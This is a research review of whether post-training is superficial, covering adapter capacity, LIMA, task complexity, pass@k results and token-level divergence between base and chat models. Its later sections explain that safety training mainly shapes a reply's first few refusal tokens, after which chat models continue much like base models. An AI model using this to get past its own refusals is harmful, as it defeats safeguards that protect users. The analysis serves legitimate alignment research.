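The one-bit figure is an upper limit, and it may hold only for this family of algorithms. A model that never gets an answer right learns nothing from the score. The figure also measures information rather than change in behaviour, and one bit is enough to choose between two completely different ways of answering if the model can already do both. It doesn't predict what training will do when it can change all the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning then produces updates of nearly full rank, even though rank 1 can be enough for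 the task.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested the argument by measuring how much adapters store. They first trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens, which can be predicted only from memory. On a small model the adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained value, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trainable.

They then trained Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct to do three-digit addition, using either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Both methods raised its accuracy from 77% to about 94–96%. The supervised adapters held about 193 bits of information specific to their 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement learning adapters held about 57.

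The contrast was sharper when Tan and colleagues planted made-up codes in the training data, such as "49" as the answer to a question about one user's code. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model seldom guessed a code correctly and so was seldom rewarded. In the addition task, the figure wasn't zero because the model usually had the right answer already and each reward reinforced the whole answer. The one-bit limit therefore applies to answers the model would rarely have given on its own. These were two artificial tasks on a small model, but the results fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do. A typical assistant has also had supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't have this limit.

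By the same measurements, an adapter can be a tiny fraction of a model's size and still hold a lot of information that the original model lacked. A rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million trained values, around 0.6% of the total. Tan and colleagues estimate that, at 2 bits per value, it could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data, about twice the size of the complete works of Shakespeare in plain text.

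### Thirteen trained numbers

That objection doesn't apply to the smallest adapters. Because LoRA's matrices have to be as wide as the layers they modify, even rank 1 means millions of trained values in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, get around this with a method called TinyLoRA. It uses

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^{T}$$

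where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the strongest singular directions and values of $W$ itself. The main experiments keep two directions per matrix. Each $P_i$ is a small random matrix that never changes, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the total for a whole model can be as low as one.

Reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution doesn't show the model which features in it matter, so supervised training has to use capacity to learn the wording as well as the method. Under reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward tend to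 cancel out over many attempts.

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 plain characters of text. A method for solving word problems could not fit in that space, so nearly all of the skill must have come from the frozen weights. The researchers' theory is that the knowledge was already in those weights and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer solutions.

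This is about as clear a case of thin training as the literature offers, but the headline overstates it. The model was an instruct model, so it had already been through post-training, and the 13 numbers measure one further step. The starting score is also uncertain. In another set of runs, which trained on harder problems and used a different evaluation, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K:

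| Numbers trained | GSM8K | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 |

Here the gain on GSM8K is 3.6 points instead of 15. A gap of 12 points between two starting scores for one model suggests that the prompt or the scoring matters a great deal, and part of the larger gain may be the model learning to present its answers as the test expects. The six-test average is better evidence. On that measure 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, and 196 achieved 87%. (The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier project.)

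The results also depend on the model. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 3 needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen2.5 7B Math, the only model in their detailed results not labelled "Instruct", improved only from 65.5% to 72.5% on GSM8K with 196 parameters. It needed 392 to reach 86.0%, and full training took it to 90.2%. Nobody has turned a base model into a general assistant by training only 13 parameters.

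The 13 numbers also act through directions taken from the model's own weights. They adjust what pretraining built and would be meaningless in a different network. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, but it makes the numbers an odd candidate for a mask, which should have some content of its own.

Those results all concern mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to programming, general knowledge and database queries, using Qwen3.5 4B. They first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate the resulting model token by token. The small version kept 84–97% of the larger one's total accuracy, which includes whatever the model could do before training. In mathematics, where they compared the two methods, imitation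 produced about 10% more reward than applying reinforcement learning directly to the tiny adapter. So a solution that fits into very few parameters may exist even where reinforcement learning has difficulty finding it.

### Equal scores, different weights

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters with full training by loss and reward, but two models that match on both can still differ in other ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such differences in the singular vectors of the weight matrices. After full fine-tuning, the leading singular vectors closely matched those of the pretrained model. After LoRA, some of the leading vectors resembled none of the pretrained model's. The researchers found these vectors, which they called intruder dimensions, in RoBERTa and in Llama models trained on mathematics, code and chat.

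The example of the swamped layer shows where intruders come from. Its rank-1 change has one nonzero singular value, 4.1. If the original weights are random numbers of size 0.02, the largest singular value of their matrix is about 2.6, so the new direction becomes the strongest. If training had spread the same total change evenly over 365 directions, each would have had a strength of about 0.2, too weak to stand out from the existing ones.

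Real models behave much like this. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found that full fine-tuning spread its changes over roughly 345 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 385 in Qwen2.5 7B. The strongest new component was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to produce an intruder.

Intruders damage what the model learned in pretraining. At equal accuracy on the new task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. But across RoBERTa training runs with different learning rates, forgetting rose with the number of intruders (a rank correlation of 0.97), and at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

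Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether the intruders caused the forgetting. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, they reduced the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.1%, while forgetting fell by a third. When they instead weakened pretrained directions of similar strength, forgetting increased. The damage also accumulated. After training on six successive tasks, with a new adapter merged into the weights each time, LoRA models had forgotten more of the earlier tasks than fully fine-tuned ones.

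This is good evidence that part of what an adapter adds is a side effect that the task doesn't need, and this side effect seems to be avoidable. On Mistral 7B, the most fragile model that Xie and Alanwar tested, a rank-256 adapter produced intruders in 91% of the matrices. Halving the learning rate reduced this to 27% and cut forgetting by about three-quarters, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 64.6% to 68.8%.

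An adapter's success proves that a small change would have been enough. It doesn't prove that post-training is thin, because ordinary post-training may not have made that change or an equivalent one. Full fine-tuning reaches similar scores by changing the weights differently, with different effects on the model's other knowledge.

### Deleting an adapter

An adapter stored as a separate file can be removed, but only because engineers designed it that way before training. Ordinary post-training changes the pretrained weights themselves, and the success of adapters is no evidence that those changes could be separated from the rest of the model in the same way.

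Engineers can remove a separate adapter only as a whole. The method doesn't assign one column of $B$ to refusals and another to mathematics, so if an adapter was trained on both, there is no obvious way to delete one and keep the other. Once engineers merge the adapter by storing $W + BA$ as the new weights, the result is an ordinary model. Anyone who kept the adapter file can still subtract it, but changes from any training after the merge may not work without the adapter, because they were learned with it in place.

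Adapters support the preserved-core claim less than they might seem to. Freezing $W$ does not guarantee that the base model's computation still runs unchanged, because an active adapter changes the inputs to later layers. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, point out that these changes can compound on their way to the output. In short reinforcement learning runs on models of 1 to 3 billion weights, they found that the KL divergence from the original model increased with the adapter's rank. A low rank may therefore limit how far the outputs drift, but their mathematical argument for this covers only a single layer.

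Xie and Alanwar took a rank-256 adapter used to teach Llama 3.1 8B mathematics, multiplied it by different factors, and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. It was 7.2 with the adapter at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times the strength. At that last setting, the model could no longer predict ordinary English, even though its pretrained weights were unchanged.

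## How much data and information a pretrained model needs

Adapter experiments limit how many parameters training can change. Researchers can also limit how many examples or instructions the model is given. If a base model needs only a few examples, or a few kilobytes of instructions, to perform like a post-trained model, then pretraining must have supplied nearly everything else. The superficial alignment hypothesis started from this kind of argument.

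### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's 1,000 training examples with care. They took 750 from community websites, mostly highly rated Stack Exchange answers and wikiHow how-to articles. They wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing dataset. The full set came to about 750,000 tokens, as much text as half a dozen novels.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA with five other systems on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

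When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's grades for its output stayed flat, while more varied questions and better answers raised them. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no dialogue, yet 45% of its replies in test conversations were excellent. Adding 30 sample dialogues raised this to 76%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a network to converse, so the base model must already have had most of that ability.

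The evaluation was narrow, though. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, objects that LIMA's published results were "unusually bare (e.g. no benchmark tests)". It also argues that a base model is a mixture of the kinds of authors who wrote its pretraining text, including dishonest and harmful ones, and that a thousand polite answers fit an honest author no better than a dishonest one who behaves well until some trigger. The post exempts RLHF from this argument, which seems too generous, since a reward model is also given only answers and would score the dishonest author just as highly. In LIMA's own safety test, 13 training examples about harmful requests were enough for safe responses to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though the failures included advice on drugging a neighbour's barking dog.

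### Benchmarks and the output layer

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues ran the kind of benchmarks that LIMA lacked. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

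$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, every tenfold increase in data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, whether from 100 to 1,000 examples or from 1,000 to 10,000. LIMA's plateau doesn't appear in these curves. But a power law of this kind also means diminishing returns, because each further improvement by the same factor costs ten times as much data as the last.

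They also trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each. The copy trained on LIMA's data scored 14.7% on GSM8K, and the copy trained on GSM8K's own practice problems scored 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on the questions that combine facts, so preference judgements aren't always this misleading. But LIMA's case rested almost entirely on such judgements, which are weak evidence about whether a model can reason.

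Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 fine-tuning examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with more. They conclude that post-training teaches some of the ability itself. But their data would look the same if fine-tuning had only made an existing ability more reliable, because they counted mistakes in single answers and did not test whether the base model could ever get a problem right.

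Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance by where a change sits in the network. They froze a Llama 2 base model and trained only a correction to $W$, the matrix that turns the final activation $h$ into token scores, so that the scores

$$(W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

gave token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. The earlier layers process a given text exactly as before, and the correction changes only how the model turns the result into tokens. Whatever the chat model's training added that this hybrid can reproduce, they call superficial.

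| Test | Base model | Base model with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score, 7B (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity score, 13B (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the chat model's gains in safety and toxicity, but only a little over half of its gain in mathematics. In one problem about a bakery, the hybrid laid out its working step by step like the chat model and then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. (Fine-tuning the same base models on LIMA's data made the toxicity scores slightly worse.)

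The safety result also supports a limited separability claim. Chen and colleagues attached the correction to a model that had lost its safety training, and it restored 88% of the lost effect without lowering the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. So it is possible to build a removable part that supplies at least the manner of refusing, though the chat model itself may produce its refusals quite differently.

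However, the output layer is an odd choice for defining "superficial", because the test then measures where a change is rather than how much information it contains. In Llama 2 7B, the output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million. Morris and colleagues raised a model's mathematics scores by training just 13 numbers, but this test would count their effect as deep because those numbers act in earlier layers.

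### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues measure the information directly in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They take a task $T$, such as grade-school mathematics, and a target score $\delta$. The complexity of the task given a model with weights $\theta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

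$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the weights. Without a model, a program that solved 90% of word problems would have to contain English, arithmetic and a way to plan solutions, so it would presumably be very long. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many such tasks, a short program is enough given access to a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off for "short" because any choice would be arbitrary. They report how scores rise with program length.

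Nobody can compute this complexity exactly. A working program of 5,000 bits shows that the complexity is at most 5,000. To prove it is no lower, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that never finish running, and no general procedure can identify those. Every measured value is therefore an upper bound.

They searched for short programs in several ways. Some programs put worked examples in the prompt. Others contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. The longest contain a trained adapter or a complete set of new weights. A program's length includes the Python script and any data or weights that come with it, but not standard software libraries.

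Before any adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph) raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Much of that program is probably the script, since the script for a prompting program takes 3,704 bits. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small image file, reached 78.4%, and longer programs hardly improved on that. A program of 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

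Reaching a model's best score took many more bits. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for its maximum of 67.6% on GSM8K, and about 25 million for its maximum on the instruction-following test IFEval. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving on GSM8K up to about 50 billion bits. It has 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 48 billion bits, so its best program was in effect a whole new model. After post-training, neither model gained much from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, so no program tested on the pretrained weights matched the best scores after post-training.

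Both sides can cite these results. Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that a few hundred bytes are enough to bring out most of an ability that took terabytes of text to build. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this view in their lay summary for the ICML conference, writing that post-training "does not add much new information". Critics can answer that post-training cut what it takes to reach strong performance with OLMo3-7B by a factor of about 500. The two sides agree on the measurements but disagree about whether making a stored ability easy to reach counts as adding something.

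The critic's numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The developers of both models included the GSM8K and IFEval training sets in post-training, so the post-trained versions had already been trained on much of what the programs would have supplied. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect. Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that continues next-token prediction on more selective data, may explain more of it. For SmolLM3, this stage covered 3.2 trillion tokens. In most of their experiments, the "pretrained" checkpoint comes from before mid-training, so some of the improvement they credit to post-training may have come from mid-training.

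The figure of 50 billion bits also seems far above the true complexity. The new weights came from training on a dataset that takes up only about 30 million bits by the paper's measurement. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the training should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The 50 billion figure probably results from the method used to search for programs and is a poor measure of how much information SmolLM3 lacked.

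Vergara-Browne and colleagues have a good reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, which is that accuracy can keep rising with more data because a higher target score has a higher complexity. But this reply also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because with no limit on program length and no fixed target score, a defender can accept almost any curve of accuracy against data. The complexity measure also covers one task at a time, while an assistant has to handle thousands. OLMo 3's developers used 45 billion tokens for post-training, which is less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining but 60,000 times the size of LIMA's training set.

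### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A score based on one answer per question can't distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. Researchers who study reinforcement learning therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. They draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

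The subtracted term is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87%. If pass@k is still zero after hundreds of attempts, the model lacks the ability for practical purposes.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. Its average pass@1 is 10%, and its average pass@100 is almost 100%. If reinforcement learning makes the model always solve one problem and never solve the other, both averages become 50%.

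Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead on single attempts, but the models they had started from caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The starting models were base models in mathematics but had already had some post-training in the other two areas. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of practice problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

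The base models could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models solved on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. The trained model's pass@k was still lower than the base model's when Yue and colleagues made it sample more randomly to match the base model's variety. This suggests that the gap isn't explained only by reinforcement learning making a model's answers less varied.

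*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved them on 23.5% of attempts and solved every one within 64 attempts. Someone who saw only its likeliest-token answers would have counted these as 29 new abilities.

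The main technical objection is that a base model allowed hundreds of attempts at a math problem can guess the right number despite a faulty argument. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a correct answer only if an automated checker also accepts the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model of DAPO-Qwen-32B overtook it, but on this stricter measure DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead for every $k$ up to 1,024.

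The hand-checked sample is too small to settle this, and the reliability of the automated verdict depends on the checker's accuracy. Guessing can't fully explain the crossover, because it also appears in programming, where an answer has to pass a full set of tests. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports no crossover on AIME for a 32-billion-weight model, which stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

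Even if Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning, their result doesn't apply to all post-training. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore add abilities if the examples demonstrate them.

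### Problems the base model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that reinforcement learning can also do this, using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about building machines that sort robots. They invented both the puzzles and the programming language for solving them, so pretraining data could not have contained solutions. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3 4B Instruct never succeeded in 128 attempts.

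Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because there were no successes to reward. So Sun and colleagues first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, then switched to pass-or-fail scoring. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly climbed, and the final model solved all the test puzzles. In related experiments, trained models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and new combinations of them, but did poorly when a task required a different kind of solution.

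A model's success rate on a task can jump from 0% to 100% without the model learning any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning mainly makes individual steps more reliable. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the solution with probability $0.8^{50}$, or about once in 70,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. It would appear to have gained a new ability, both to users and when measured by pass@k, although it could already perform every step.

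Results like these depend on what the base model has already learned, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by pretraining small models of 100 million weights on synthetic word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applying reinforcement learning at various levels of difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 never did. When the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, pass@128 improved on harder problems by up to 42%. Lucky guesses can't account for the gain, because an answer counted only if every step was correct.

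They also varied how much pretraining data came from a second kind of story setting. Reinforcement learning could not carry the skill over to that setting when it made up 0.1% or less of the data, but at 1% it could, even for the hardest problems. They think this explains why published studies disagree. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers well, while the studies that found large gains used tasks it barely covers. The models are tiny and the problems artificial, but no other experiment here controls so closely what the base model had seen.

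*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) turned this idea into a diagnosis that developers could make before training. They would measure how often the base model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each step on its own. If both are high, reinforcement learning should mostly amplify what the model can already do. If the steps are reliable but complete solutions are rare, reinforcement learning may teach the model to combine them. If steps are missing, the model probably needs other training first. In experiments with three small models, however, checkpoints that had mastered every step could still fail to improve when no attempt during training produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice in combining the steps made reinforcement learning effective again.

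Agents that use tools might be another exception to the pessimistic result, because they can gather information that resampling can't provide. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts, while the original model solved 77. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems reduced the number to 73.

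Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but their evidence is slight. The trained model solved five problems that the original had missed, and missed one that the original had solved. On mathematics problems, which they included as a control and didn't train on, each model solved three that the other missed. The models therefore differed on six problems even where the researchers expected no effect, so the five-to-one result could easily be chance. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning, nine problems against one, is more convincing.

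Together, the Manufactoria puzzles and the synthetic word problems are good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it didn't usably have before, though short training runs on familiar mathematics seldom do so. The superficial alignment hypothesis describes those short runs and LIMA's chat style well, but it is wrong as a general claim about what post-training can do.

### From small models to the frontier

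Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training runs. The leading companies do much more post-training, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it now takes more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute. Single attempts at a task have also become very long. In one day of a Microsoft AI production run cited by Lambert, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, and the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. By comparison, one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 self-contained programming problems.

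Much of this extra compute may teach the model little. A 93-minute attempt graded pass or fail still supplies at most about one bit of information. Some of the compute also goes to monitoring the models' reasoning, an overhead OpenAI puts at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

Small studies could also understate what long training does. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement came from better formatting, and then progress seemed to stop. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper attributes to a modest but real gain in reasoning. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training or many rounds of interaction with an environment would change their result.

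Recent recipes that merge specialist models into one, such as DeepSeek V4's, use distillation. In Yue and colleagues' tests, distillation expanded the range of problems a model could solve, but the teacher in those tests was much stronger than the student. The specialists in these recipes all start from the same fine-tuned model, so the student may gain less from them.

The obvious test would be to run pass@k on a frontier model and its base model, using tasks that pretraining barely covers. Outside researchers can't do this for the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies don't release the base versions.

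## Where the outputs differ, token by token

Tests like pass@k treat a whole solution as one result, even if it runs to hundreds of tokens. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version one token at a time shows more precisely where they differ. Much of the case for the thinness claim comes from these comparisons.

### Giving both models the same text

Researchers give both models the same request and the same partial reply, and record the probabilities each model assigns to the next token. Then they add the next token of the reply and repeat. Because both models always see identical text, a difference at one position can't come from the models having written different things earlier.

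Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and post-training has raised the probability of a refusal opening from 1% to 90%. Treating all other openings as a single alternative, the KL divergence at this position is

$$0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.01} + 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.99} \approx 3.8$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now give both models the request followed by "I cannot". The base model has read plenty of refusals, so it continues this one 90% of the time, against 95% for the post-trained model. The divergence is now

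$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.02$$

The models disagree sharply about whether to refuse, but hardly at all about how a refusal continues.

The divergence over a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over replies $y$ that the post-trained model writes to request $x$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

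Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before position $t$. If the refusal continued for another 300 tokens at 0.02 nats each, they would contribute 6 nats, more than the opening did. So a curve can drop steeply after the first token and still get most of its total from later tokens.

The results also depend on who wrote the text the models read. Comparing the models on the post-trained model's own reply shows whether the base model would have chosen the same tokens. Comparing them on a harmful answer from another source shows how the post-trained model would continue a text it would almost never write itself.

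### An early result on chat

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, made this method popular in 2023. They checked how the base model ranked the chosen token at each position in a post-trained model's answer. At most positions, that token was also the base model's first choice. The exceptions were largely stylistic, such as transitions, disclaimers and the wording of refusals. They then gave base models a fixed prompt with a few sample answers in an assistant's style, and the base models came close to tuned ones in a comparison of chat answers.

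The prompting result is stronger evidence than the high agreement between tokens. Much of that agreement is to be expected, because grammar and the preceding words almost determine many of the tokens in any text. After "the United", two unrelated models would probably both choose "States". The agreement rate would be more informative if compared with the rate for two base models from different companies. Counting tokens also gives a comma the same weight as the word "not". As with LIMA, success in chat is weak evidence about mathematics or programming.

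### Refusals and their first few words

Refusals are the best-studied case. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 and Gemma models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with a refusal phrase and continue from there. The table shows how often these answers were harmful.

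| Opening given to the base model | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any added words, the Llama chat model gave no harmful answers and the Gemma chat model gave them 2.1% of the time. Adding five or six words was enough to make a base model nearly as safe on this test as a chat model. This works because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked, and the base model learned this pattern in pretraining.

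This doesn't prove that the chat models rely on the same pattern, so Qi and colleagues also measured where the models differ. They collected harmful answers to the 330 instructions and calculated the divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a reply has opened without a refusal, these chat models often continue much as their base models would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

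The paper says, a little loosely, that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to text that the model itself writes, and a chat model almost never writes these harmful answers, so the penalty barely applies to them. The curve is better read as a test of what safety training taught the model to do in an unfamiliar position, which was apparently very little.

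"Shallow" is also a matter of degree. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* reports a similar measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the divergence fell from about 1.8 nats to about 0.5 over roughly 20 tokens. Half a nat is still substantial. In the earlier example, the shift from an even choice between "Sure" and "No" to a 90–10 split was a divergence of only 0.37 nats.

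Bach and colleagues also examined the tokens that the base model favoured more strongly than the post-trained model did. Most were line breaks, quotation marks, brackets and other formatting, and the most frequent was the token that ends a text. Some tokens must always fall into this group, because each model's probabilities add up to one. The base model was also from Llama 3.1 and the instruct model from Llama 3, so part of the difference may not come from post-training. Still, the list suggests that much of what remains in the tail is style.

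### Why training takes the shortcut

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. Even if the second factor stayed at 1, the model would still pass any test that lets it choose its own opening.

Qi and colleagues think the usual methods don't train a model to do more than open with a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In RLHF, the reward model scores replies written by the model being trained. Once those replies reliably open with a refusal, harmful openings are rare, so training can seldom penalise what would follow them.

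Two papers from 2026 turn parts of this account into mathematics. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a reply given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the training signal for reducing harm at position $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\,\big]$$

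The covariance measures how much the choice of the next token changes the expected harm. If every available token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to training.

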